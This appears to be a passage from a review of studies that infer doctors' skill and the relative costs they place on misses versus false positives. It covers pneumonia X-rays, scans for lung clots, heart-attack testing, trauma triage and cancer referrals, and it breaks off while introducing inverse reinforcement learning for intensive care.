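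A radiologist who diagnoses nobody is at the bottom left of the graph, and one who diagnoses everybody is at the top right. The curve between these points rises steeply at first, because the most obvious cases are diagnosed first, and then flattens. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line. A better radiologist has a higher curve, and a perfect radiologist's curve reaches the top left corner, where every sick patient is diagnosed and no healthy patient is.

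The curve shows the combinations of error rates a radiologist can achieve. Skill determines which curve a radiologist is on, and the weight they give to misses relative to false positives determines their point on it. If two radiologists are equally skilled, the one who gives more weight to misses will be further up the same curve, with more true positives and more false positives. If they differ in skill, the more skilled one can have more true positives and fewer false positives than the other.

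### Radiologists who diagnose more also miss more

Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each see 10,000 similar patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 100 more patients than the other. Anywhere from none to all of the extra diagnoses could be correct, so the radiologist who diagnoses more should miss between 0 and 100 fewer cases.

Chan and colleagues split patients into two halves according to how often their radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. The half whose radiologists diagnosed it more often had 134 more diagnoses and 15 more misses per 10,000 patients. Those patients were slightly sicker according to their records, which accounts for about 5 of the 15 extra misses. At the 44 better-balanced sites, the same half had 118 more diagnoses and 9 more misses, and the patients' characteristics account for less than one of the 9.

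A regression on all the radiologists, adjusted for patients' characteristics, gives a steeper relationship, with 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses (34 at the 44 sites). The radiologists who diagnose more must be less accurate, and their lower accuracy must add more misses than their extra diagnoses prevent. Radiologists who diagnose equally often also differ in how often they miss cases, which couldn't happen if they were all on the same curve.

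This result depends on random assignment and a reasonable measure of misses, but not on assumptions about the shape of the curves or what radiologists want. A patient who goes to a hospital outside the veterans' system isn't counted as a miss, but the pattern holds among veterans who get most of their care inside it. It also holds when only patients likely to need admission can count as misses.

The finding is a problem for the method of comparing a lenient judge with a strict one. Applied here, that method would put the marginal patient's risk of pneumonia at minus 29 per cent, which would imply that diagnosing pneumonia and prescribing antibiotics causes the disease. The method assumes that one of the two radiologists being compared would diagnose every patient the other would, and this fails when they see different things in the same X-ray.

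Researchers typically test that assumption by checking whether a decision maker who acts more often does so in every recorded group of cases. Chan and colleagues ran this check for older and younger patients, white and non-white patients, day and night arrivals, and patients at high and low predicted risk, and the assumption held every time. But the radiologists disagree about which patients within each group have pneumonia, and comparing groups can't detect that.

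### From error rates to a cost ratio

Deriving a cost ratio from this result requires more assumptions. The first step is to place each radiologist on the graph. The records show the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses and the share they miss, but not how many of the diagnosed patients had pneumonia. With random assignment, though, the share of patients who have pneumonia should be the same for every radiologist. Chan and colleagues estimate it at 5.1 per cent of the patients at risk.

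Of 1,000 patients at risk, 51 have pneumonia. The average radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 105 of them and misses it in 10 who have it, so 41 of the diagnoses are correct and 64 are false positives. The true positive rate is therefore about 80 per cent, and the false positive rate is about 7 per cent.

The next step is to find the curve that goes through this point. Chan and colleagues assume that each patient has an underlying severity, which follows a normal distribution, and has pneumonia if that severity is above a cut-off. The radiologist sees only a noisy version of the severity, which is also normally distributed. Skill is the correlation between the true severity and the noisy version, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Each level of skill gives one curve, and the curves never cross, so any point belongs to exactly one of them.

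The slope of the curve at the radiologist's point gives the cost ratio. Take 10,000 patients at risk, 510 of them with pneumonia and 9,490 without. Suppose that by diagnosing slightly more readily, a radiologist would raise the false positive rate by 1 percentage point and the true positive rate by 2.8 points. That means about 95 more false positives and 14 fewer misses, or nearly 7 false positives for each miss avoided. A radiologist who stops at this point must consider a miss nearly 7 times as bad as a false positive. In general,

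cost ratio = (healthy patients / sick patients) / slope of the curve.

This approach assumes that radiologists know their own skill and how common pneumonia is, choose the best cut-off given both, and weigh missed cases against false alarms the same way for every patient. The main version of the model also assumes that skill and this relative weight are uncorrelated across radiologists.

Chan and colleagues also treat 34 per cent of patients as not at risk, because many X-rays are taken for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, such as a suspected broken rib. They allow for people who develop pneumonia after the X-ray, which no radiologist could have spotted, and estimate that this happens to 2.6 per cent of the at-risk patients who were healthy and undiagnosed.

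Of every 1,000 X-rays, 22 lead to a recorded miss, and the model treats about 15 of those, or roughly 70 per cent, as pneumonia that developed later. The 2.6 per cent figure comes from radiologists who seem to have no false positives but still have some misses. On the assumed curves, a radiologist with no false positives must be almost perfect, so the remaining misses must be new cases. With a different family of curves, some of them might be real mistakes.

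### The estimates

| | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (correlation with true severity) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost ratio | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |
| Decision threshold | 15% | 13% | 11% |

The average radiologist acts as if missing pneumonia were 6.71 times as bad as diagnosing it in someone who doesn't have it, which means diagnosing anyone whose risk is above about 13 per cent. This ratio doesn't vary very much among the radiologists, and is only about 1.4 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

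Differences in skill affect diagnosis and miss rates more than differences in cost ratio do. If every radiologist had average skill but kept their own cost ratio, diagnosis rates would vary 39 per cent less and miss rates 78 per cent less. If every radiologist had the average cost ratio but kept their own skill, diagnosis rates would vary 29 per cent less and miss rates would vary about as much as before. The 39 and 29 per cent needn't add up to 100, because skill and cost ratio jointly determine how many patients a radiologist diagnoses. An earlier draft by Chan and colleagues gave 44 per cent instead of 39.

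More skilled radiologists tend to be older and to specialise more in chest X-rays. They also write shorter reports but spend longer on them. So "skill" here may partly be effort, or how clearly a radiologist explains a finding to the physician.

### Why a less skilled reader should diagnose more

The example below applies Chan and colleagues' formulas and estimates to two radiologists who both have a cost ratio of 6.71. Each sees 1,000 patients at risk, 51 of whom have pneumonia.

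| | Patients diagnosed | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.93, own choice | 95 | 49 | 5 |
| Skill 0.76, own choice | 118 | 82 | 15 |
| Skill 0.76, held to the other's rate | 95 | 62 | 19 |

Both radiologists diagnose anyone whose risk seems to be above 13 per cent. The skilled one can tell that most patients are well below that and some are well above it. Many more X-rays look ambiguous to the less skilled one, and an ambiguous X-ray might mean a risk of 15 or 20 per cent. Someone who thinks a miss is nearly seven times as bad as a false positive should diagnose those patients. The less skilled radiologist therefore diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases, as in the veterans' records.

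Anyone comparing only their diagnosis rates, 118 and 95, would wrongly infer different cost ratios, as with the two doctors of unequal skill in the first section.

The relationship between skill and the best diagnosis rate reverses at very low skill, as it did for the unskilled doctor when few patients were ill. With a cost ratio of 6.71, the best rate rises with skill until the correlation reaches about 0.72, then falls. Most of the radiologists in the study are above that level.

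### Why a uniform diagnosis rate can do harm

Guidelines that make doctors behave more alike can harm patients when the doctors differ in skill. Suppose a hospital makes the less skilled radiologist in the example diagnose only 95 patients. This avoids about 20 false positives but adds a little over 3 misses. Each miss is as bad as 6.71 false positives, so the added misses are as bad as about 22 false positives, and the rule does slightly more harm than good. Health economists have usually attributed differences between doctors to preferences or styles of practice, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, and on that view such guidelines should help patients.

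Both radiologists already use the same decision threshold, so requiring them to share one would be fine. They still make different numbers of diagnoses, as the two hospitals in the first section did, but here the difference comes from the radiologists rather than the patients.

Chan and colleagues simulated several policies on a scale where 0 is the current situation and 1 is a world with no errors:

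| Policy | Gain |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | −0.003 |
| Best rate for each radiologist's skill | 0.004 |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 0.059 |
| Combine two radiologists' readings of each X-ray | 0.348 |

The loss from a uniform rate is tiny and well within the margin of error (standard error 0.015). So the study shows that such a rule could do harm and probably wouldn't do much good, but not that it would do serious damage. Improving skill looks far more promising, though the figure for combining two readings is an upper bound because it assumes the two radiologists make independent mistakes.

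The simulations also treat the radiologists' average ratio, 6.71, as the right one for society. If society's ratio were very different, changing diagnosis rates could help a lot. For example, if misses didn't matter at all, a rule that nobody gets a diagnosis would be a big improvement. Improving skill beats a uniform rate for any social ratio between 5.6 and 7.9, but that range also comes from what radiologists already do.

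### How much of the ratio comes from the assumed curve?

The records give only one point per radiologist, which isn't enough to determine a slope. To see how much the assumed curve matters, take the average radiologist again. About 39 per cent of the patients they diagnose have pneumonia, as do about 1.1 per cent of those they send home undiagnosed. If they diagnose the patients who seem most at risk, the marginal patient's risk must be between those two figures. The radiologist could therefore be weighing a missed case anywhere from 1.6 to 88 times as heavily as a false alarm.

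The assumed curve narrows this range to one number, but other plausible curves go through the same point:

| Curve | Decision threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' curve | 14% | 6.3 |
| Standard signal detection curve (two normal distributions with equal spread) | 10% | 8.8 |
| Power curve (true positive rate equals false positive rate raised to a fixed power) | 5% | 19 |

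These figures are calculated with the share of patients with pneumonia fixed at 5.1 per cent. Re-estimating the whole model with a different curve would change both that share and the estimate of later pneumonia. Without the model, Chan and colleagues can only say that between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent of the patients at risk have pneumonia.

Chan and colleagues' robustness checks vary the sample, the definition of a miss and the adjustments for patients' characteristics, but keep the normal distributions. Even so, the average ratio varies considerably. It is 7.9 with fewer adjustments, 9.7 when only patients likely to need admission can count as misses, and 13.0 at the 44 better-balanced sites. A ratio of 13.0 would put the threshold at 7 per cent instead of 13 per cent. Raising or lowering the share of patients not at risk by half hardly changes the ratio.

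Sampling error is also large. The estimate of 6.71 has a standard error of 1.7, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 10. At the 44 sites, the interval for a typical radiologist is roughly 4 to 45. The two estimates are consistent, but the sites with the best evidence of random assignment give only a very imprecise estimate of the ratio.

The estimates of how much skill matters vary less across the same checks for miss rates than for diagnosis rates. Equalising skill removes 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in miss rates and 29 to 65 per cent of the variation in diagnosis rates. The 29 per cent comes from the check restricted to likely admissions, where equalising cost ratios removes more of the variation, 39 per cent.

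It seems safe to conclude that these radiologists differ in skill and that this accounts for most of the differences in misses. They also probably consider a miss worse than a false positive, since even the lowest ratio consistent with the average radiologist's error rates is above 1. The figure of 6.71 is much less certain.

### When the weights differ between patients

The model gives each radiologist a single cost ratio, but a good doctor might reasonably have several. Missing pneumonia is more dangerous in a frail patient, and antibiotics are riskier for someone who reacts badly to them. Suppose a radiologist is cautious with half of their patients and diagnoses 93 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy. With the other half they are stricter, and diagnose 61 per cent of the sick and 2 per cent of the healthy. Both points are on the same curve. The averages, 77 and 11 per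 cent, are below it, because someone with the same skill and one fixed cut-off could diagnose 87 per cent of the sick while diagnosing 11 per cent of the healthy. An analyst who sees only the averages will underestimate this radiologist's skill.

This objection can go much further. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023) compare doctors with a machine's ROC curve. They show that a doctor who uses all the information perfectly could still have any pair of error rates below the curve, if the weights the doctor puts on errors vary from patient to patient in the right way. What looks like a lack of skill could therefore always be an unusual set of values, unless the analyst limits how much the weights can vary.

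Chan and colleagues deal with one version of this by letting misses be worse in more severe cases, which are also easier to see. Each radiologist still has a single cut-off, and the model works much as before, but the inferred cost ratio now depends on skill. Less skilled radiologists miss more of the severe cases, so they appear to have higher cost ratios even if their values are the same as everyone else's. Chan and colleagues' main estimates do show somewhat higher ratios among less skilled radiologists, which this effect could partly explain.

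Radiologists may also be wrong about their own skill. Those who overestimate it will usually diagnose too few patients and so seem not to mind misses very much. Chan and colleagues assumed that every radiologist had a ratio of 6.71, then calculated what each would have to believe about their own skill to diagnose as many patients as they do. They found a belief that fits for most radiologists, so much of the spread from 5.60 to 7.91 could reflect mistaken beliefs instead of different values. If so, skilled radiologists would be roughly right about their skill, and less skilled ones would tend to overestimate it. That overconfidence is partly a result of the method, though, because two beliefs often fit equally well and the researchers always chose the one that assumed higher skill. They also note that the ratio may reflect outside incentives as well as a radiologist's own values.

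Better data would help with some of these problems. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) adapts the approach to decisions that doctors have to make before a test result comes back. The result arrives whatever the doctor decided, so the researchers can see both false positives and misses without using random assignment to infer them. But they still use a model to get the shape of each doctor's curve.

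Measuring the slope directly would require at least two points on the same radiologist's curve. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the consequences of a diagnosis change but the radiologist's skill does not. An antibiotic shortage might be such a case, if it made radiologists more reluctant to diagnose pneumonia but no worse at detecting it.

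## Which patients doctors test or refer: blood clots, heart attacks, trauma and suspected cancer

Diagnostic tests leave a better record than pneumonia treatment does. When an emergency doctor orders a scan for a blood clot, the result usually shows whether the patient had one, so an analyst can count how many scans found a clot and how many didn't. The analyst still can't see how many unscanned patients had clots.

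In this section, acting means ordering a test or referring a patient to a specialist. A false positive is testing or referring someone without the disease, and a false negative is not testing or referring someone who has it.

### From scan results to a doctor's threshold

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Such a clot can kill within hours, but its symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, have many other causes. The data are claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, for 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered a scan at 3.8 per cent of these visits, and 6.9 per cent of the scans were positive. (The claims don't include the scan itself, so a scan counts as positive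 if the hospital then admitted the patient with a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism.)

The tenth of doctors who ordered the fewest scans ordered them for 1.7 per cent of their patients, compared with 8.2 per cent for the tenth who ordered the most. The doctors who ordered more scans found fewer clots per scan, which suggests that their thresholds for ordering one were lower. If all doctors had the same threshold and some ordered more scans only because their patients were riskier, those doctors would have found more clots per scan.

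To estimate each threshold, Abaluck and colleagues look for marginal cases, the patients who only just got a scan. They use the claims to predict each patient's chance of getting one. Some patients got a scan despite a very low predicted chance, presumably because the doctor noticed something at the bedside.

Suppose a doctor scans anyone whose risk is above 6 per cent, and that bedside findings add between 0 and 4 percentage points to the risk estimated from the claims. If that estimate is 5 per cent, the doctor scans the patient whenever the bedside findings add more than 1 point. The patients scanned in this group have risks between 6 and 9 per cent, and about 7.5 per cent of their scans are positive. If the estimate is 2.1 per cent, the doctor scans the patient only when the bedside findings add nearly the full 4 points. These patients all have risks just above 6 per cent, so the share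 of their scans that are positive gives the doctor's threshold.

Abaluck and colleagues treat the tenth of scanned patients with the lowest predicted chance of a scan as marginal. The average threshold is 5.6 per cent, which gives a cost ratio of about 17. The standard deviation across doctors is 5.4 percentage points after correcting for statistical noise. A doctor with a threshold of 2 per cent has a ratio of 49 and one with a threshold of 11 per cent has a ratio of 8, so these doctors seem to differ far more than the radiologists did.

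Skill could still explain some of that difference. The method assumes that bedside findings are equally informative for every doctor, but the radiologists differed a lot in what they could see in an X-ray. When Abaluck and colleagues let the quality of this private bedside information vary between doctors, the estimated thresholds varied about as much as before.

### A positive scan is not always a clot

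The 5.6 per cent is the probability of a positive scan, and some positive scans are wrong. Abaluck and colleagues assume that a scan detects 83 per cent of clots and gives a false positive in 4 per cent of patients without one. A patient with a 2 per cent risk of a clot then has a 5.6 per cent chance of a positive scan, mostly because of false positives. The average doctor's threshold is therefore about a 2 per cent risk of a clot, which gives a cost ratio of nearly 50. Without false positives, the same 5.6 per cent would correspond to a 6.7 per cent risk of a clot and a ratio of 14.

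The scan's error rate also matters for deciding whether doctors order too many scans. Abaluck and colleagues use outside estimates of costs and benefits to calculate the best threshold for ordering one. They value a life at $1 million, a low figure because the patients are 77 years old on average. Treating a clot lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. A scan costs $300, and treatment costs $2,800 plus about $1,700 for medical harm. With these figures, doctors should order a scan when the chance of a positive result is at least 6.2 per cent.

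By that standard, 84 per cent of the doctors order too many scans. The average threshold is only slightly below 6.2 per cent because a few doctors with very high thresholds raise it. But if the scan wrongly shows a clot in 3 per cent of healthy patients instead of 4, the best threshold falls to 5.0 per cent, so 67 per cent of the doctors order too many scans. If the scan never wrongly shows a clot, the best threshold is 1.5 per cent, so only 10 per cent order too many. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured this error rate.

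The best threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. It would be 4.3 per cent if the costs of scans and treatment were ignored, so a doctor who thinks only of the patient's health could reasonably scan people whom an insurer would not want scanned. Emergency medicine has no agreed standard. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a recent study of Medicare patients, notes that the "optimal diagnostic yield remains undefined".

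### Risk factors that get too much or too little weight

Doctors can also set a sensible risk threshold for scanning but misjudge which patients are above it. If they judge risk well, two patient characteristics that raise the chance of a scan by the same amount should also raise the share of positive scans by the same amount. If one of them raises that share more, doctors are giving it too little weight.

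| Characteristic | Scanned: with / without it | Positive scans: with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay in the past 30 days | 4.7% / 3.8% | 19.8% / 6.6% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7% / 3.8% | 10.2% / 6.8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 4.7% / 3.6% | 5.2% / 7.4% |
| Black | 3.1% / 3.9% | 8.5% / 6.8% |

Patients who had recently been in hospital were only slightly more likely than others to get a scan, but their scans were three times as likely to be positive. After adjusting for other characteristics, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that doctors underestimated these patients' risk by 11 percentage points. Doctors overestimated the risk for patients with COPD, a lung disease, seemingly because it causes breathing trouble that resembles the symptoms of a clot. Across all patients, doctors misjudged the risk by 2.3 percentage points on average, which is a lot when the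 typical threshold for testing is 5.6 per cent.

Emergency doctors may not know a patient's medical history, so some of these mistakes could come from missing records rather than poor judgement. Some may not be mistakes at all. Doctors may scan fewer Black patients because they underestimate the risk, or because they require a higher risk before scanning a Black patient. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations. The data also can't distinguish a doctor with a low threshold for scanning from one who overestimates every patient's risk.

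They prefer the explanation that doctors misjudge risk because they see no good reason why finding a clot should matter less in, for example, a patient who recently left hospital. They make an exception for Alzheimer's disease, where treatment may be worth less. Their reasoning is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about which values are reasonable, like the normative assumptions of Armstrong and Mindermann. For Black patients, a hospital would want to correct the problem under either explanation.

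### Which costs more, a bad threshold or bad judgement?

Abaluck and colleagues simulated two improvements. In one, every doctor with a threshold below 6.2 per cent raises it to that level, which halves the number of scans and is worth about $8 million over the ten years of data. In the other, doctors keep their thresholds but judge risk correctly from the characteristics in the claims. They then order slightly more scans and find about 2,500 more positive cases, on top of the 5,000 they already find. This is worth about $36 million, or $28 million when the researchers estimate the correct weights on one half of the data and test them on the other.

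Misjudged risk therefore seems to cost about four times as much as low thresholds. But Abaluck and colleagues left out the losses from under-testing by doctors whose thresholds are too high, because that estimate depended too much on the assumed distribution of thresholds. A few doctors who scan almost nobody could do considerable harm, so the total cost of bad thresholds may be much larger than $8 million.

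The simulation also relies on the model to predict what scans would have found in patients who were never scanned. Checking these predictions would require knowing what happened to those patients afterwards.

### Heart attack tests that find nothing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a top-ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015, and followed the patients after they left. They asked whether doctors tested the right patients for a heart attack, which they define as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A doctor can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries to look for a blockage. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure.

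Doctors ordered one of these tests at about 3 per cent of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer count a test as positive if the patient then had a stent (a tube that opens the artery) or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6 per cent of the tests. They trained a machine-learning model on three quarters of the patients to predict which tests would be positive, then applied it to the remaining quarter. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including age, past illnesses, old laboratory results and the main symptom.

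The model could be wrong, so they used it only to sort patients into risk groups and then checked the actual outcomes in each group. Among tested patients, 1 per cent of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55 per cent in the tenth with the highest.

They considered a test worthwhile if its cost per life-year was no more than $150,000. The cost per life-year is the cost of testing and treatment divided by the years of life gained. If testing and treating a group of patients costs $900,000 and gains them 6 years of life, the cost per life-year is $150,000.

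| Tested patients | Cost per life-year gained |
|---|---|
| All | $89,714 |
| Fifth with the lowest predicted risk | $1,352,466 |
| Next-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Fifth with the highest predicted risk | $46,017 |

Testing looks like good value on average, even though 62 per cent of the tests were for patients whose predicted risk was too low to meet the limit. This is the problem of average and marginal cases again, since the average includes many tests with very little benefit.

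### Patients who needed a test and didn't get one

Doctors also left many patients with a high predicted risk untested. This may not be a mistake, because doctors see how a patient looks and what later checks show, which the model doesn't include. Taken literally, the model's predictions imply that testing the untested high-risk patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times as many as doctors found in that part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. When they added the heart tracings from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which doctors had seen, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

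So they counted how many untested patients, in the next 30 days, died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or had heart damage or a blockage that doctors found late. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 per cent. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1 per cent, so testing everyone would make no sense. But in the two highest-risk groups, which contained just under 1 per cent of untested patients, the rate was 8.3 per cent, so the doctors' private information did not mean these patients were at low risk.

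Doctors might still have recognised the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients aged 80 and over, those with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer, and untested patients whose doctors had recorded heart damage. They then looked at ECGs, which are cheap and harmless, so doctors order one for anyone they suspect of heart trouble, even someone who can't have surgery. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 27 per cent had no ECG, so their doctors probably suspected nothing. Of the patients without an ECG, 4.3 per cent had a serious event within 30 days. Among high-risk patients who didn't have a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6 per cent.

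A natural experiment gives more direct evidence that testing would have helped. Some triage shifts lead to more testing than others, and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on high-testing shifts, though patients overall did not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that if all the highest-risk patients had arrived on the shifts that tested most, their death rate over the following year would have fallen from 7.7 to about 5.2 per cent.

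That effect looks too large. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also assume, based on clinical trials, that prompt treatment of a blockage reduces deaths and lasting harm by 25 per cent. Even on the shifts that tested most, many high-risk patients would go untested, and many of those tested would have no blockage, so the whole group's death rate should fall by much less than that. The trials compared early treatment with later treatment, so patients whose blockage would otherwise go unnoticed might gain more than the trials suggest. Chance or other differences between shifts could also have inflated the estimate. It supports the conclusion that testing helps high-risk patients, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

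It is also unclear how many needed tests doctors fail to order. Mullainathan and Obermeyer first estimated the number at 61 per cent of current tests, so adding these and cutting the wasteful ones would leave the total almost unchanged. Their later presentation, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, put it at 16 per cent, which would mean total testing should fall by nearly half. In both versions, doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. National Medicare data show the same pattern but don't include ECGs, so they don't allow the same checks.

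### Why no single cost ratio fits

Suppose a doctor has a cost ratio of 9 and so tests anyone who seems to have a risk above 10 per cent, but misjudges two patients:

| Patient | Actual risk | Doctor's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, few other risk factors | 3% | 12% | Test |
| Nausea, worrying old laboratory results | 20% | 6% | No test |

If the doctor judges risk correctly, the ratio must be at least 32 to explain the first decision and at most 4 to explain the second, so no single ratio explains both. A very cautious doctor would test both patients, and one who minds unnecessary tests much more would test neither. Payment for each test can't explain the pattern either, because it gives doctors a reason to test more people but not to skip the riskiest.

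Only mistakes that put patients in the wrong order of risk show up this way, so a doctor who overestimates everyone's risk to the same degree would still seem consistent. Finding both over-testing and under-testing is therefore good evidence of error, but not finding both doesn't show that a doctor judges risk well. Economists who study bail judges have turned this reasoning into a formal test for prediction mistakes.

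The argument applies to one doctor at a time, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer mostly analyse a whole hospital. A hospital could both overtest and undertest if half its doctors tested too readily and the other half too reluctantly, even if all of them judged risk perfectly. Comparing shifts makes this explanation less likely. Even the shifts with the highest testing rates tested only 32 per cent of the highest-risk patients, while testing 3.0 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. On the shifts with the lowest testing rates, the figures were 6 and 0.4 per cent. But several doctors may work on the same shift, so this isn't quite the same as observing one doctor make both mistakes.

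A doctor might also weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary test differently for different patients. Missing a heart attack in someone with chest pain is hard to defend in court, so a doctor who fears being sued might mind it more than missing one in someone with nausea. That could explain some of the extra tests for chest pain, but not why so many high-risk patients had no ECG, which costs little and would have protected the doctor as well as the patient.

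Mullainathan and Obermeyer find signs that doctors use too simple a picture of risk. In one set of statistical models, the one that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also relied too much on the most typical symptoms. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. The doctors who scanned for lung clots seem to have made a similar mistake with COPD.

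If doctors misjudge risk, pressing them to order fewer tests can do harm. On low-testing shifts, doctors saved money by testing fewer patients who didn't need a test, but they also tested far fewer of those who did. Better judgement would shift tests from the patients who don't need them to those who do. Similarly, Currie and Macleod found that better decisions about births meant fewer caesarean sections for low-risk mothers and more for high-risk ones.

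### Trauma triage: 28 physicians, ratios from 16 to 45

Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, calculated cost ratios for individual emergency physicians judging how serious an injury was. This is only a conference abstract, and it reanalyses thresholds that an earlier study reported for 28 physicians.

Signal detection theory describes a physician's threshold by the strength of evidence the physician requires. Suppose 1 in 10 injured patients needs a trauma centre, so the odds are 9 to 1 against. A physician who wanted to make the fewest total errors would send a patient there only if the evidence was at least 9 times as likely in a severe case as in a mild one. Suppose another physician sends patients even when the evidence is only 0.3 times as likely in a severe case. Dividing 9 by 0.3 shows that this physician weighs a miss 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary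 transfer. For a patient right at this threshold, the odds of a severe injury are 1 to 30, so the physician accepts 30 unnecessary transfers of such patients to avoid one miss.

Herzog calls the result a benefit–harm ratio and reports values from 16 to 45 for the middle 90 per cent of the physicians. If this is benefit divided by harm, as the name suggests, it equals the cost ratio, and the thresholds run from about 6 per cent down to 2 per cent. But the abstract is ambiguous, because it describes the calculation as the ratio of the physician's threshold to the neutral one, which would give harm over benefit.

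Herzog objects that how a hospital weighs a patient's risks depends on which physician is on duty. This objection is fair if the differences between physicians are real, but the abstract gives no margins of error, and small errors in estimating a low threshold change the ratio a lot. Even real differences may not come from physicians' values. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, list beliefs, training, experience, colleagues, payment and time pressure among the influences on doctors' decisions. Herzog suggests telling physicians their ratios, which would at least let them say whether they agree with them.

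### Cancer referrals: asking about risk and choice separately

In all these studies, the researchers have to guess what the doctor believed. In *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) instead asked doctors directly, much as Manski had recommended. They showed 200 family doctors in England descriptions of nine imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctors said how likely they were to make an urgent referral and whether the risk of cancer was negligible, low, medium or high. The doctors then saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk and could change both answers.

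Afterwards, the doctors answered general questions about their values. They rated the benefits and harms of referral for patients, for the health service or society, and for themselves or their practice. They also rated how bad it was to miss a cancer and how bad it was to refer someone unnecessarily.

Earlier work by the same group offers some evidence that doctors have a stable inclination to refer. When 165 family doctors took part in two studies about a year apart, one on bowel cancer and one on cancers of the upper digestive tract, those who referred readily in one tended to do so in the other. Their ability to tell the two kinds of patient apart was not correlated between the studies.

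The algorithm's figure changed the doctors' views of risk more than their decisions:

| Share of answers | Before seeing the figure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is medium or high | 71% | 64% |
| Likely or highly likely to refer | 65% | 64% |
| Uncertain | 16% | 13% |
| Unlikely or highly unlikely to refer | 19% | 23% |

Doctors kept the same referral answer three quarters of the time. When they changed it, they moved away from referral more often than towards it. English guidance recommends referral when the risk of cancer is at least 3 per cent. If "uncertain" counts as a wrong answer, the share of answers that followed this guidance rose from 69 to 75 per cent. Without the uncertain answers, it rose only from 85 to 87 per cent, so the figure mainly helped doctors decide.

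The effect may have been small partly because six of the nine patients chosen had a risk of 5 per cent or more, well above the recommended threshold. A doctor who lowered their estimate of the risk from high to medium still had good reason to refer.

The doctors' values predicted their referrals even after Kostopoulou and colleagues accounted for the doctors' judgments of risk. The benefit to the patient mattered most, followed by benefits and harms to the health service or society. Benefits and harms to the doctor or practice had no detectable effect, but the patients were hypothetical, so doctors didn't risk a hospital complaining about too many referrals. Doctors who thought a miss was much worse than an unnecessary referral were also more likely to refer, but the effect was small. A typical difference between doctors on this question, about 24 points out of 100, corresponded to about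 a tenth of a step on the five-step referral scale.

Seeing the algorithm's figure did not significantly weaken the influence of these values. We would expect this from the threshold formula, because a risk estimate gives the probability of cancer but not the harm of missing it. However, the risk categories were coarse, so two doctors who both said "medium" may have had different probabilities in mind. Some of the apparent difference in values could therefore be a difference in beliefs.

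Doctors in the study also said how many referrals of people without cancer they would accept to find one cancer, which is close to stating a cost ratio. The median answer was 33, which corresponds to a threshold of about 3 per cent, almost exactly the official one, but 17 per cent of doctors said 90 or more. The answers did not significantly predict which doctors referred more, but the data were too weak to rule out a connection.

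The referral choices also can't show which of these numbers the doctors act on. None of the imaginary patients had a risk between 2 and 5 per cent, so a doctor with a cost ratio of 20 and one with a ratio of 48 would refer the same six patients.

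## Intensive care: inferring goals from sequences of treatments

A family doctor usually decides once whether to refer a patient. In intensive care, a clinician whose patient has dangerously low blood pressure decides every few hours whether to give fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), or both. Each choice affects the patient's condition at the next decision.

A single cost ratio doesn't describe the treatment of low blood pressure well, because it compares two mistakes about one unknown fact, such as whether the patient has a blood clot. Here the clinician already knows that the pressure is low and has to weigh the harm of low pressure against the harm of the drug used to raise it. The benefit of an hour on the drug also depends on what happens over the following hours.

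### A patient with two states

Researchers describe a sequence of treatments in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the patient's condition when the clinician decides, the action is the treatment, and the reward is a number for how good each hour is. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Researchers use reinforcement learning to search for the policy that yields the most of a given reward over time. When they have recorded states and actions but don't know the reward, they can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for one that would make the recorded policy the best.

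According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell defined the inverse problem in 2000 for two reasons. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward to pursue in tasks where nobody could easily write one down.

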